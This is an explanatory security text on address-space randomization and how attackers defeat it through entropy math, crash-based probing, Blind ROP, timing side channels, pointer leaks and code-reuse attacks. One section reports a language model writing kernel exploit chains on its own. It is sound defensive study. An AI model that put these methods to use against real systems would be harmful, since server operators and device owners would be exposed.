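With 16 bits of entropy, an attacker needs on average about 32,768 guesses if the random choice is fixed and 65,536 if it changes after every guess. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) made this comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* and pointed out that one extra bit of entropy would also double the work. Changing the choice more than once between guesses doesn't help further, so re-randomizing adds the equivalent of at most one bit against blind guessing.

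The gain from re-drawing is small because a failed guess eliminates only one value in 65,536. That raises the next guess's chance of success to one in 65,535, and re-drawing removes only that improvement. After 1,000 guesses, the attacker has a 1.53% chance of having succeeded against a fixed value and a 1.51% chance against a changing one. The difference becomes large only late in the search. After 65,536 guesses, the attacker is certain to have succeeded against a fixed value but still has a 37% chance of having failed against a changing one.

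### The attack on Apache

Shacham and colleagues tested how long 16 bits of randomness would withstand an attack in practice. They attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux, with PaX's address randomization and non-executable memory switched on. That version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one modeled on a real bug in an Oracle module for Apache.

Because the memory was non-executable, the researchers had to reuse code from the standard C library. Such an attack usually needs two addresses, one in the library (16 random bits) and one on the stack (24 random bits). But Apache had already left a pointer to the attacker's input on the stack, at a predictable distance from the overflow. The researchers used that pointer, so they did not have to guess the stack address.

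Apache's design also kept the random memory layout the same from one guess to the next. A parent process creates child processes to handle connections, and every child inherits the parent's layout. A wrong guess crashed one child, and the parent replaced it with another that had the same layout.

Each try made the program jump to a guessed address for a library function that pauses execution. The connection closed immediately if the guess was wrong and hung for 16 seconds if it was right. ASLR moves a library as a unit, so finding this function gave the researchers the address of every other function in the library, including one that runs commands.

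In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. The researchers concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization did little more than slow worms slightly. Randomizing all 20 bits available on a 32-bit machine would have made the attack take only 16 times as long, or about an hour.

#### Were the conditions fair?

The paper drew objections on Dailydave, a security mailing list. In *Re: Re: On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, Eren (2004) quotes a detailed objection signed "Brad" and sent from an address at grsecurity, the project whose website hosted PaX. Brad argued that the researchers had chosen ideal conditions and generalized from them. They seemed to have attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet. Their Apache server accepted 150 simultaneous connections, which other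 server programs would not. They also had 24 fewer bits to guess because of a convenient pointer on Apache's stack.

The first two points affect the time but not the number of tries. Even if the attack took a hundred times longer, it would finish in six hours. The pointer matters much more. By the researchers' count, an ordinary attack would have to search 40 bits if the attacker had to guess both addresses at once, and 25 bits if the attacker could find one before the other. At their test's speed of about 150 tries a second, the first search would take more than a century and the second about a day. So the 216 seconds is a fair figure for flaws that need only the library's address, but not for every overflow on a 32-bit machine.

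The two sides also disagreed about whether a crash monitor would stop the attack. PaX had recommended pairing ASLR with one, and Brad thought it would need fewer than five crashes to recognize the attack. Shacham and colleagues had already argued that a monitor that shuts the server down lets anyone take a business offline, while a more tolerant one lets the attack continue. If the monitor reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine tries a minute and still expect to succeed in two and a half days.

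Brad's best argument was that a failed try can expose the flaw the attacker is using. PaX could save a copy of the program's memory at each crash, and an administrator who had the copy analyzed could find and fix the flaw. An attacker who had kept that flaw secret would then lose the use of it everywhere. This deters attackers, provided somebody examines the saved copies.

### What 64-bit addresses changed

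Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 random bits, which they considered enough to rule out blind guessing over a network, but actual systems have provided fewer. The table combines the formulas above with the Linux measurements from the previous section and treats all positions as equally likely. The last column assumes 150 tries a second against a fixed choice.

| Bits | Example | Average tries, fixed choice | Average tries, new draw each time | Average time, fixed choice |
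|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Libraries under PaX, 32-bit | 32,768 | 65,536 | 4 minutes |
| 19 | Large libraries, Linux 6.4 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 29 minutes |
| 29 | Program code, Linux 6.4 | 268 million | 537 million | 21 days |
| 40 | The 2004 estimate for 64-bit machines | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 116 years |

Three weeks of continuous crashes would be hard to miss, so 29 bits of randomness is a good defense against blind guessing on most servers. Large libraries lost ten of those bits in newer Linux kernels, which shortens the attack to about half an hour and makes it much easier to miss. A 32-bit program gains no extra protection from running on a 64-bit machine, because its addresses are still short.

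### Testing one part at a time

The formulas assume that a try reveals only whether the whole guess was right. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. If a secret has b parts with s possible values each, guessing it whole takes up to s^b tries, while testing each part separately takes up to b × s.

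Testing each byte separately reduces the maximum number of guesses for a four-byte secret from 2^32, about 4.3 billion, to 4 × 256 = 1,024. It also makes a longer secret less useful to the defender, because a fifth byte adds only 256 guesses instead of multiplying the maximum by 256, as it would in a blind search.

#### Instruction-set randomization

*Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) applied this idea to instruction-set randomization. With XOR encoding, each key byte affects only one byte of code. The attacker injects a byte and checks whether the processor decodes it into an instruction with a visible effect, such as returning control so that the server replies normally. A wrong guess usually crashes the process. After a right guess, the attacker knows both the byte sent and the instruction it became, and XORing the two gives the key byte. The attacker then moves to the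 next position.

This version works only if the server replies before the injected instruction's side effects crash it, which the researchers expected to be rare. Their more general version uses a two-byte instruction that jumps back to itself, so a correct guess puts the process into an endless loop and the connection stays open. The attacker has to guess the first two key bytes together, which takes up to 65,536 tries, but can then guess the remaining bytes one at a time. Against the repeated four-byte key that Kc and colleagues had proposed, the first version needs at most 1,024 tries and the second at most 66,048.

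RISE, the other early design, used a key as long as the program, but the attacker needs only enough key bytes to cover the injected code. Sovarel and colleagues wrote a 98-byte loader that could run a longer attack in small pieces, so about 100 key bytes were enough. Their program found 100 key bytes in an average of 8,636 tries, or about six minutes, and succeeded in all 100 trials. A blind search for 100 bytes would have had to cover 2^800 possibilities.

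After the first dozen bytes, each byte took fewer than 24 tries on average. Intel's conditional jump instructions come in pairs with opposite conditions, so one of each pair always jumps. By trying both members of a pair, the attacker could get partial feedback on a key byte, finding its first half before searching for the second.

The researchers had to modify RISE for this attack, so the results don't show that RISE itself was broken. The original gave each child process its own key bytes for any memory the parent had not yet run code from. That would have included the memory holding the injected code, so what the attacker learned from one child would not have applied to the next. The researchers also wrote the small target server with a deliberate flaw and switched ASLR off. The weakness is the combination of byte-by-byte XOR and a key that stays the same across crashes. Sovarel and colleagues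 suggested encoding instructions with a modern block cipher, which hides the key even from someone who knows what a piece of code decodes to, but decoding every instruction this way might be too slow.

Adding ASLR would make the first step harder, because the attacker can't test a key byte without knowing where the injected code is. Evans and colleagues calculate that guessing 24 bits of address and one key byte together would require a 32-bit search. The search is that large only if the attacker can't test the address separately. Once the first guess succeeds, the attacker knows the address, and the remaining key bytes take no more guesses than they would without ASLR.

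#### Reading the stack by crashing the server

In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues used partial feedback to attack 64-bit Linux servers that had ASLR, non-executable memory and stack canaries. If an overflow lets the attacker choose exactly how many bytes to overwrite, the attacker can overwrite just one byte beyond the buffer with a guess. If the guess matches the value already there, the server keeps running. Otherwise, it usually crashes. Each byte takes 128 tries on average.

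The overflow first reaches the canary, a secret value with 56 random bits. Guessing all the bits at once would take 2^55 tries on average, but guessing the seven bytes one at a time takes about 900. Beyond the canary is the return address, which reveals where the program's code is. The researchers assumed 28 bits of ASLR entropy and compared 134 million tries for guessing the address blindly with 640 for reading it byte by byte.

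Bittau and colleagues then attacked programs they had no copy of. They made the program jump to one address after another and used the pattern of crashes, replies and stalled connections to identify useful gadgets, until they had enough to make the server send them its own code. They called this method Blind ROP, after return-oriented programming. The attack took 2,401 requests and one minute against the web server nginx, and 1,950 requests and five minutes against a server that a colleague had written and kept secret. Against an older version of the database MySQL, it took 3,851 requests and 20 minutes, mostly because MySQL was slow to restart.

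This weakens binary diversification, because an attacker can learn how a server's binary is arranged if the server tolerates a few thousand crashes. nginx logs every crash, but the attack might be over before anyone reads the log.

The method depends on the server restarting with the same secrets. If ASLR gives the whole program a new layout after each crash, the byte-by-byte search fails. MySQL restarted with new random values but was still vulnerable, because its main program sat at a fixed address by default and the flaw let the attacker skip over the canary. Load balancing can also stop the attack by sending successive requests to machines with different layouts.

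Re-drawing the key helps far more here than against blind guessing. If every crash brings a new four-byte key, the attacker has to guess all four bytes correctly in a row, which takes about 2^32 tries on average instead of at most 1,024. Evans and colleagues therefore consider re-randomization most promising against attacks that collect a secret piece by piece.

### When a new draw helps the attacker

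Frequent re-drawing can also make an attack possible. Horn (2025), in *abusing CONFIG_RANDOMIZE_KSTACK_OFFSET to assist with exploitation*, describes a case in the Linux kernel. The option in the title shifts the kernel's stack by a random amount each time a program makes a request to the kernel (a system call). The shift is a multiple of 16 bytes from 0 to 1,008, which gives 64 possible positions, or six bits of randomness.

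Horn was writing an exploit that started inside the Chrome browser's sandbox, which restricts what web content can do. He could already read kernel memory, and a bug let him change a value, but only at certain distances from fixed boundaries in memory. He wanted to change a length stored on the kernel's stack. Without randomization, that length would never have been where the bug could reach it. Because randomization kept moving the stack, he could repeat system calls and read the stack's position until the length was within reach, and he triggered the change only then.

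In the k-layout game, the attacker has to commit to an exploit before learning which layout was drawn. Horn could see each draw first and skip the bad ones with almost no penalty. Even if only one position in 64 is suitable, an attacker like him needs 64 calls on average. Six bits would have been weak protection anyway, but here the randomization was worse than none, because it was bound to eventually produce a suitable arrangement that could never have occurred without it.

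Horn suggests that choosing the offsets once per boot might avoid this, because the attacker would have to wait for a restart or move to another machine to get a new draw. But two calls of the same type would then always have the same offset, which helps an attacker who needs the calls' stacks to line up. An attacker who only needs to know an offset would also have longer to use it. How often to re-draw the offsets therefore depends on whether the attacker benefits more from a stable value or from repeated chances at a favorable one.

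### A checklist for estimating the cost

An estimate of how long a random choice will hold needs five pieces of information:

- Bits: count only those that the attack has to guess. Apache had 40 random bits across its library and stack addresses, but the attack needed 16 of them.
- Feedback per try: find out whether a crash, delay or error message lets the attacker test part of the secret. If it does, add the costs of the parts instead of multiplying them.
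- Tries allowed: if the limit is five, a blind attack on a fixed 16-bit choice succeeds about once in 13,000 times. The limit has to cover the whole service, because an attacker with many hijacked computers can send each try from a different one.
- Cost of a failed try: it may be nothing, as in Horn's case, or it may be a log entry, the loss of a secret flaw or a crash of the whole machine.
- Number of targets: an attacker who will accept any victim can try each machine once. If the machines have independent 16-bit draws, this takes 65,536 tries per captured machine on average, the same as re-drawing after every try. A crash monitor on any one of them would record a single crash.

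## Finding the leaks that reveal the random choice

The estimates so far assume that an attacker has to guess the random choice. An attacker who can learn it needs only one try, whether it has 16 bits of randomness or 40.

Addresses leak in four ways. A bug may let an attacker read memory, or the time an operation takes may depend on a secret address. A program may also include an address in its ordinary output, and some parts of a system may have fixed addresses.

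### How one pointer reveals a whole block

A pointer is an address that a program stores so that it can find something later. The return addresses on the stack are pointers, for example. Suppose ASLR loads a library at the random address B. A function at distance d from the start of the library is then at

P = B + d.

Randomization moves a library as a unit, so each item stays at a fixed distance d from the library's base address B. An attacker with another copy of the library can find d from that copy. If the program leaks the item's address P, the attacker can compute B = P − d and locate everything else in the library.

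One complete leaked pointer therefore removes all of the library's entropy. A partial leak also helps the attacker, because each leaked bit halves the search. Leaking 19 of 29 random bits leaves 1,024 possible positions, so the attacker needs about 512 guesses on average.

The same arithmetic works on the operating system kernel, because KASLR also shifts whole sections of code. *CacheOut* (2020) describes an attack on Intel processors. When these processors switch from the kernel back to an ordinary program, they can leave traces of the kernel's data in a small, fast memory. The researchers first searched all these traces and found that a pointer to one kernel function always appeared in the same place. The attack then had to read only that eight-byte pointer, and it broke KASLR in under a second.

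A leaked pointer reveals the location of only the block it points into. Linux gives the kernel's code and its heap separate random offsets, so an attacker who needs an address in each usually has to find two leaks.

### Bugs that let an attacker read memory

A memory disclosure is a bug that gives an attacker data the program should have kept private. For instance, a program may trust a length the attacker supplied and copy too many bytes into its reply.

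Binary diversification looked like an answer to leaked pointers. If a compiler has shuffled every function separately, the address of one function does not reveal the others. Snow and colleagues (2013) got around this in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse*. Their attack needs a bug that lets the attacker read memory repeatedly, and it starts from a single leaked pointer to code:

1. Memory comes in whole pages, so the attacker can safely read the entire page around the pointer.
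2. The instructions on that page include jumps and calls to code on other pages. The attacker works out where they lead and reads those pages as well.
3. The attacker searches the collected pages for gadgets and assembles an attack that fits this particular copy.

In a browser, a script on a malicious web page can do all this automatically while the victim has the page open. The number of possible layouts no longer matters, because the attacker reads the one in use. But the attack works only if the program can read its own code as data, so later defenses try to prevent such reads.

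#### The PHP exploit of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let outsiders run code on web servers. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) traces the problem to PHP processes running out of memory. When this happens, the process abandons its current task and may leave a data structure half built, which the cleanup code then treats as complete.

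Attackers made millions of attempts within hours of the fix, but TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reports very few breaches and says ASLR was probably the reason. That explanation is plausible. Tom's Hardware puts the number of vulnerable servers in the tens of millions. If attackers made one attempt on each of 20 million servers, always guessing the same address, they would probably capture none with 29 bits of randomness and about 38 with the 19 bits that recent Linux kernels give large libraries.

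The security company VulnCheck then built an exploit that doesn't have to guess. According to IlSoftware.it's *PHP2Shell supera anche ASLR* (2026), it uses one of the flaws to leak information from memory, then uses that information to run code. It works on 64-bit Intel-type servers with ASLR on and error messages hidden, as they normally are on public sites. The same exploit works unchanged on every release from PHP 8.4.10 to 8.4.26, so it is more portable than Tom's Hardware suggests when it says an attacker has to know the exact version and build.

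The exploit may not work on every kind of server. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026), an advisory from another security company, lists confirmed attacks through this flaw when PHP runs inside the Apache web server. It says the code appears vulnerable under PHP-FPM, which runs PHP as a separate service, but that nobody has demonstrated a complete exploit there.

ASLR may therefore have stopped the first wave of crude attacks without protecting servers against a more skilled attacker. But it is uncertain how much ASLR contributed to the small number of breaches. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* gives other reasons, including the work of adapting the exploit to each target and the difficulty of making money from stolen data.

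### Measuring time

A side channel reveals a secret through some effect of a computation other than its result, such as how long the computation takes. Researchers at Graz University of Technology have used two timing side channels to find kernel addresses, one in the processor and one in the kernel itself. Both attacks require that the attacker can already run an ordinary program on the machine.

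#### Timing the processor

A processor keeps recent translations of virtual addresses into physical ones in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), so that it can reuse them quickly. An ordinary program is not allowed to read kernel memory, but it can run an instruction that prefetches a kernel address, preparing it for later use. The program receives no data, but the time the instruction takes shows whether the address is in use and whether its translation was already in the TLB.

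In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad*, Maar, Giner and colleagues first used this timing attack to find the large regions of kernel memory. One is the linear map, through which the kernel reaches all physical memory. On 64-bit Intel-type machines, Linux starts it at a multiple of 1 gigabyte within a 64-terabyte range. That allows 65,536 positions, or 16 bits of randomness, as many as in the attack on Apache. The timing attack found the linear map and the other main regions in less than a second, and its wrong guesses didn't cause crashes as those against Apache did.

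To corrupt a particular kernel object, such as the record of a user's privileges, an attacker needs its exact location. The kernel usually maps its memory in units of 2 megabytes, so the TLB reveals only which of these units an object is in. The researchers examined 127 kernel defenses and found three that make the kernel map some objects in 4-kilobyte pages instead, which makes the leak 512 times more precise. The three defenses enforce strict memory permissions or give the kernel's heap or stack a separate virtual region.

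The attacks took between 0.3 and 17.8 seconds, depending on the object. A single attempt succeeded between 51% and 98% of the time across the nine types of object. The attacker can recognize most failures and try again, which raised the success rate to at least 96%. Heavy load on a laptop lowered the rate for the kernel stack to about 93%. The researchers tested Intel processors from the 8th to the 14th generation.

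Maar and colleagues also built complete attacks that used the leaked locations and succeeded in at least 99.99% of runs. But a helper module supplied the initial memory error, so a real attacker would still have to find a suitable bug. Maar and colleagues argue that one of the three defenses, the virtual kernel stack, makes the system less secure overall because it prevents few real attacks and lets an attacker find the stack's location in 0.3 seconds.

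#### Timing the kernel's data structures

In *KernelSnitch*, Maar, Juffinger and colleagues (2025) timed lookups in a kernel hash table, which stores entries in numbered buckets. A formula called a hash function determines which bucket each entry goes into. To look something up, the kernel goes through the entries in one bucket, so the lookup takes longer when that bucket holds more entries.

Linux uses a hash table to keep track of threads that are waiting for something. The bucket depends on a value that the program chooses and on the secret address of the kernel's record of that program's memory. The attack works as follows:

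1. The attacker's program puts thousands of waiting threads into one bucket.
2. It tries other chosen values and times each lookup. A slow lookup means that the value leads to the same crowded bucket.
3. It then goes through every possible address of the secret record and calculates which bucket each chosen value would lead to. The correct address reproduces all the collisions that the program observed.

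The researchers counted about 2^35.5, or 49 billion, possible addresses. A few collisions are enough to identify the right one. Linux creates 256 buckets per processor core, so a 16-core machine has 4,096, and a wrong address reproduces any given collision about once in 4,096 times. The expected number of wrong addresses that reproduce c collisions is

2^35.5 / 4,096^c.

This is about 0.7 for three collisions and less than 0.0002 for four. The whole attack took less than 65 seconds.

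The attacker's program checks these 49 billion guesses by calculation, so a crash monitor cannot count them. The limit on tries that protects a server against blind guessing therefore has no effect.

In *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks*, Maar later repeated the attack on nine Linux systems, including laptops, a Raspberry Pi and a Google Pixel phone. The attack found the secret record in every run. Maar then added a step that makes the kernel reuse the record's memory for objects that attackers more often want to corrupt. In 500 runs per system, the longer attack succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on eight systems and 76.2% on the phone. It typically took less than a minute on a laptop with 20 usable cores and less than five minutes on a virtual machine with two.

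The attack makes no invalid memory access, so hardware that checks for such accesses doesn't detect it. Linux 6.16 introduced a version of the table that can leave the secret address out of the calculation, but Maar found that any program can switch it off for itself.

### Ordinary output

A program can reveal a memory address without a memory error or timing measurements. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, looked for such leaks in Apple software. Its *Pointer leaks through pointer-keyed data structures* (2025) concerns programs that accept outside data, rebuild it in memory and send it back.

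The data was a dictionary, a collection of keys with a value for each. Apple's software stored dictionaries in hash tables, and for one special object, NSNull, it used the object's address to choose the bucket. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the attacker sends a dictionary containing NSNull and number keys chosen to fill certain buckets. The program goes through the buckets in order when it sends the dictionary back, so NSNull's position among the numbers shows which bucket it was in, which gives the remainder when its address is divided by the size of the table.

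HEAL Security, another security news site, adds that tables of different sizes together reveal the whole address. For example, suppose the address is a number from 0 to 76. A table with 7 buckets shows that dividing the address by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, and a table with 11 buckets shows that dividing it by 11 leaves a remainder of 5. Only 38 fits both. If no two table sizes share a factor greater than 1, the remainders determine the address as long as the product of the sizes is at least the number of possible addresses. Five such tables with around 1,000 buckets each would be enough to identify any address on a 47-bit system.

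Project Zero found no real Apple service that attackers could use in this way and demonstrated the leak in its own test program. Apple fixed the underlying behavior in March 2025. The recommended remedy is to avoid using addresses as keys or to mix a secret into the hash function. A secret should also block the last step of the KernelSnitch attack, which requires the attacker to calculate the kernel's hash function.

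Sometimes a program reveals an address on purpose, perhaps because its developers didn't consider it secret. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report finding a way around KASLR in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. It uses a kernel pointer that the Linux kernel deliberately gives to ordinary programs. They withheld the details until developers had fixed the leak.

### Parts that never move

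An attacker doesn't need a leak if a useful part of memory is always in the same place. *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (Project Zero, 2025) shows that the linear map is one such part on phones and other devices with 64-bit Arm processors. The researcher, Seth Jenkins, had found a bug that let him write anywhere in a Pixel phone's kernel memory, but without a leak he didn't know where to write.

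The linear map covers physical memory in order, so a byte's position in the map depends only on its physical position. If the map starts at M and physical memory starts at R, the byte at physical address x appears in the map at

M + (x − R).

On the phones that Jenkins examined, M and R are both constants. Linux once had code to randomize the map on Arm, but it had not worked for some time, and the developers eventually dropped the feature, partly because Linux lets people add memory to a running computer. Android's version of Linux uses short addresses that leave little spare room, so the kernel puts the map at the lowest possible address to leave room for memory added later. Project Zero says that Linux could support both features but that its developers chose not to do the work.

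Pixel phones make this worse because they load the kernel at the same physical address each time they start. Any item in the kernel's fixed data therefore also has a constant address in the map. KASLR still moves the kernel's usual virtual address, but an attacker can calculate this second address in advance and use it to reach the same data. The attacker can read and write data through the map but cannot run code through it, so the fixed address doesn't help with gadgets. Attackers often don't need to run code in the Linux kernel, though, because changing the right data can give them control.

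Some phones, such as the Samsung S25, do load the kernel at a random physical address. But an attacker can fill a large part of memory with data and rely on some of it landing in a predictable place. Jenkins tried this on a Samsung S23, filling about 5 gigabytes after each of 100 restarts. Some physical pages contained his data every time, so he could expect to find it at a known kernel address, at least on a phone that had recently restarted.

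Project Zero reported the fixed linear map to the Linux kernel team and the fixed loading address to Google's Pixel team. Both teams considered the behavior intended. Pixel may randomize the loading address later, but nobody had immediate plans to randomize the map. The fixed map also speeds up timing attacks. It left Maar far fewer addresses to search on the Pixel and the Raspberry Pi.

### Exploit chains written by a language model

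Finding a leak and combining it with a second bug used to require an expert. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Mythos Preview could do this with no human help beyond an initial instruction. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen working exploits for the Linux kernel, each combining two to four vulnerabilities. KASLR is one reason it had to combine them. A bug that lets an attacker write to kernel memory is of little use without knowing what is at each address, so the model paired it with a bug that let it read memory. In one exploit, the model used the first vulnerability to get around KASLR, the second to read an important kernel record and the third to change freed memory, giving the user full control of the machine.

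Anthropic describes another chain in more detail, built on two bugs that developers had already fixed. The first bug let a program read kernel memory one byte at a time. The processor uses a table of pointers to kernel functions, and Linux keeps a copy of it at an address that never changes. The exploit read one complete pointer in eight reads, then subtracted the function's known distance from the start of the kernel to find where the kernel began. The attacker's own data was in a region with a different random offset, so the exploit had to find its address separately, on the kernel's stack, where a function had temporarily saved it. The second bug then let the exploit take control.

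The work took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The exploit required a permission that ordinary users don't have on most well-protected machines.

#### FreeBSD and Linux over a network

Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old overflow in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a machine running that server. FreeBSD does not randomize its kernel's address, so the exploit did not need a leak to find its gadgets. The compiler also had not added a canary to the vulnerable function.

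The exploit had to find one secret, an identifier with 2^32 possible values that was derived from the machine's identity and the time the service started. But another request, which required no login, returned the server's identity and the approximate start time, leaving only a few values to guess. This was a leak through ordinary output, although the secret had nothing to do with memory addresses.

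On Linux, Mythos Preview found many bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defenses, of which KASLR is only one.

These are Anthropic's claims about its own model. When it published them, software developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, so outsiders could check few of the details. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

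#### Tests on known bugs

Academic tests provide some independent support. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It contains 41 patched bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For the harder tasks, the test reruns each exploit with several random memory layouts, so an exploit that contains an address leaked from one layout will fail on the others. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 bugs. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

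Hacktron's test with PHP2Shell shows how much models still differ. The company gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a server running the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. GLM 5.3, an open model that anyone can download, got the exploit to run locally but had not broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours. Two other open models never completed the first step, the memory leak. Hacktron tested only one server, so the times are weak evidence about other targets, but the leak was an obstacle for the weaker models.

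### Does KASLR still stop attackers?

Project Zero argues that nobody should rely on KASLR to stop a local attacker, who can already run a program on the machine. Jenkins had reached that conclusion about Intel-type computers three years earlier. He still considers KASLR important against remote attackers, who can only send data over a network, and regrets that Linux developers have become so fatalistic that they no longer fix its gaps.

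Carlini and colleagues sound more confident. They expect language models to weaken defenses that only make an attack tedious, because a model can get through the steps quickly. They contrast these with defenses that impose "hard barriers", and give KASLR and non-executable memory as examples.

The two positions would be compatible if KASLR were a strong barrier against remote attackers but a weak one against local attackers. The leaks described above provide some support for this.

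| Leak | Where the attacker has to be | Does the leak need a memory error? |
|---|---|---|
| CacheOut | Local | No |
| TLB timing | Local | No |
| KernelSnitch | Local | No |
| PHP2Shell | Remote | Yes |
| Apple's hash tables | Possibly remote, but shown only in a test program | No |
| Linear map on Arm | Either, since the address is constant | No |

A local attacker can often learn a kernel address without finding another bug, because processor timing or a shared data structure reveals it. A remote attacker usually has to find a bug that sends memory contents back over the network. Anthropic's results fit this pattern. All the Linux kernel exploits it reports were local, and the successful remote attack was against a kernel with no address randomization.

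But the comparison between FreeBSD and Linux is weak evidence for KASLR itself, because the two systems had different bugs and the vulnerable FreeBSD function also lacked a canary. A fair test would give a model the same bugs with KASLR on and with it off. ExploitGym, another academic test that Cheng and colleagues describe, has a switch for this. Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks with KASLR and other protections switched off, so the result doesn't show how many attacks KASLR would have prevented.

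The distinction between local and remote attackers is also less clear than it appears. Somebody who attacks a phone through a malicious web page starts out remote, but once they have taken over part of the browser, they are running code on the phone and can use local leaks against the kernel. Carlini and colleagues describe a web page that did this, combining a browser exploit with two others to gain the ability to write to the kernel. KASLR is strongest when the attacker's first target is the kernel itself, as with a network file server. On a Pixel phone, a remote attacker who could write to kernel memory would know the fixed address of the kernel's data just as well as a local one.

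The distinction also doesn't explain why Anthropic calls KASLR a hard barrier right after describing local attacks that got past it. One possible reason is that KASLR, unlike a defense that only adds steps, requires the attacker to have a piece of information, which extra work can't supply unless there is a leak to find. But then KASLR is only as strong as the leak is hard to find, and on the tested Intel machines a local program could find the kernel's main regions in under a second. Project Zero's account therefore fits the evidence better.

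Laboratory results may still overstate how often real attackers use timing. Project Zero says neither it nor Google's threat intelligence group has seen anyone use a hardware side channel to get around KASLR in a real attack on Android. Attackers may have had easier options, including the fixed linear map. Jenkins recommends removing that option by randomizing the map, the kernel's physical address and the choice of physical pages. Attackers would then have to use timing attacks, which these changes would not stop.

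## Making a leak less useful: unreadable code and parallel variants

A leak harms the defender when the attacker can turn it into an address that works. Researchers have tried to prevent this in two ways that don't depend on randomizing the layout again. The first lets the processor run the program's code but stops attackers from reading it. The second runs several versions of a program side by side so that no single address works in all of them.

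### Code that runs but cannot be read

Just-in-time code reuse defeats binary diversification by reading the shuffled code while the program runs. Execute-only memory blocks this step. The processor can fetch instructions from an execute-only page, but any attempt to read the page as data causes an error.

Making code unreadable is not enough by itself. *Readactor* (Crane, Liebchen and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes direct disclosure, in which the attacker reads the code, from indirect disclosure, in which the attacker finds pointers to code among the program's data. Suppose the compiler has shuffled whole functions but left their contents alone. An attacker who finds a pointer to a function can use another copy of the program to work out where all that function's gadgets are. In an experiment on Internet Explorer 8, the researchers found 144 such pointers leading to 74 pages of code, which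 contained enough gadgets for an attack.

Their system, Readactor, combines three measures:

1. A modified compiler puts functions in a random order and varies which registers they use. It also removes the tables of data that compilers often leave among instructions, since the program could no longer read them there.
2. The processor makes all code execute-only. Intel's ordinary page permissions can't do this, so Readactor uses a second layer of permissions that Intel added in 2008 for virtual machines.
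3. The compiler replaces pointers to code with pointers to trampolines, which are single jump instructions in execute-only memory.

Suppose a function is at address 5,000 and its trampoline is at 91,000. The program's data contains only the address 91,000. When the program calls that address, the trampoline jumps to 5,000, but an attacker can't read the trampoline to find the function's address. The order of the trampolines doesn't reveal the order of the functions either, because the compiler shuffles the two separately.

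Crane and colleagues measured each part on SPEC CPU 2006, the tests that Payer had used for ASLR.

| Parts of Readactor switched on | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine layer alone | 1.1% |
| Execute-only code | 2.5% |
| Hidden pointers alone | 4.1% |
| Execute-only code and hidden pointers | 5.8% |
| Everything, including shuffled code | 6.4% |

Return addresses account for most of the slowdown from hiding pointers, because programs call functions constantly. Hiding only the other function pointers slowed the tests by 0.2%. The researchers also protected the whole Chromium browser, which has more than 16 million lines of code. Scrolling through popular websites became 4.0% slower, and a demanding set of browser tests ran 12% slower. The researchers had to switch off some debugging features that trace return addresses, and the prototype did not yet hide the pointers that C++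 uses to handle errors.

### Using a secret without learning it

Crane and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who finds a trampoline can still call the whole function behind it. Two years later, six of the eight Readactor researchers helped show how much an attacker can do with that. Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues (2017), in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse*, describe an attack that never learns where any code is:

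1. On an unprotected copy of the program, the attacker notes which function pointers the program keeps in its data at some recognizable moment, such as when it opens a file.
2. The attacker reads the same data on the protected server at the same moment. The values are different, but each must be the disguised pointer for the corresponding function.
3. The attacker copies a disguised pointer over another one. The next time the program uses the overwritten pointer, it calls the function the attacker chose.

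The attack requires a memory error that lets the attacker read and change the program's data. A busy server's data changes quickly, so the researchers tampered with a lock that threads use to take turns, which froze one thread while they read its stack. The freeze made the attack easier but wasn't essential. In 2,500 snapshots of the web server nginx taken over ten seconds, the pattern they wanted appeared about 12 times, and they could still identify it without false matches.

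They built two exploits against nginx and one against Apache, and all three took control of servers protected by every part of Readactor. In the k-layout game, each of these exploits works against every layout.

The same problem affects any secret that a running program has to use. A thief with a stolen hotel key card can open the door without knowing the code stored on it. Similarly, a program has to keep references to its own functions in its data so that it can call them, and an attacker who can redirect the program can use those references without decoding them. Encrypting the pointers doesn't help if the program will decrypt whichever one it finds in a given place.

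A stronger defense would make a stolen pointer useless outside its original location. Rudd and colleagues suggest attaching a cryptographic code computed from the address where the pointer is stored, so that a copy stored elsewhere fails the check. An earlier system that worked this way slowed the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmarks by 52%. Arm processors can check signed pointers in hardware. However, *ROLoad-PMP* (2026), a proposal for protecting kernels and device firmware, notes that an attacker can still reuse a signed pointer wherever the program expects the same modifier, an extra value used to compute the signature.

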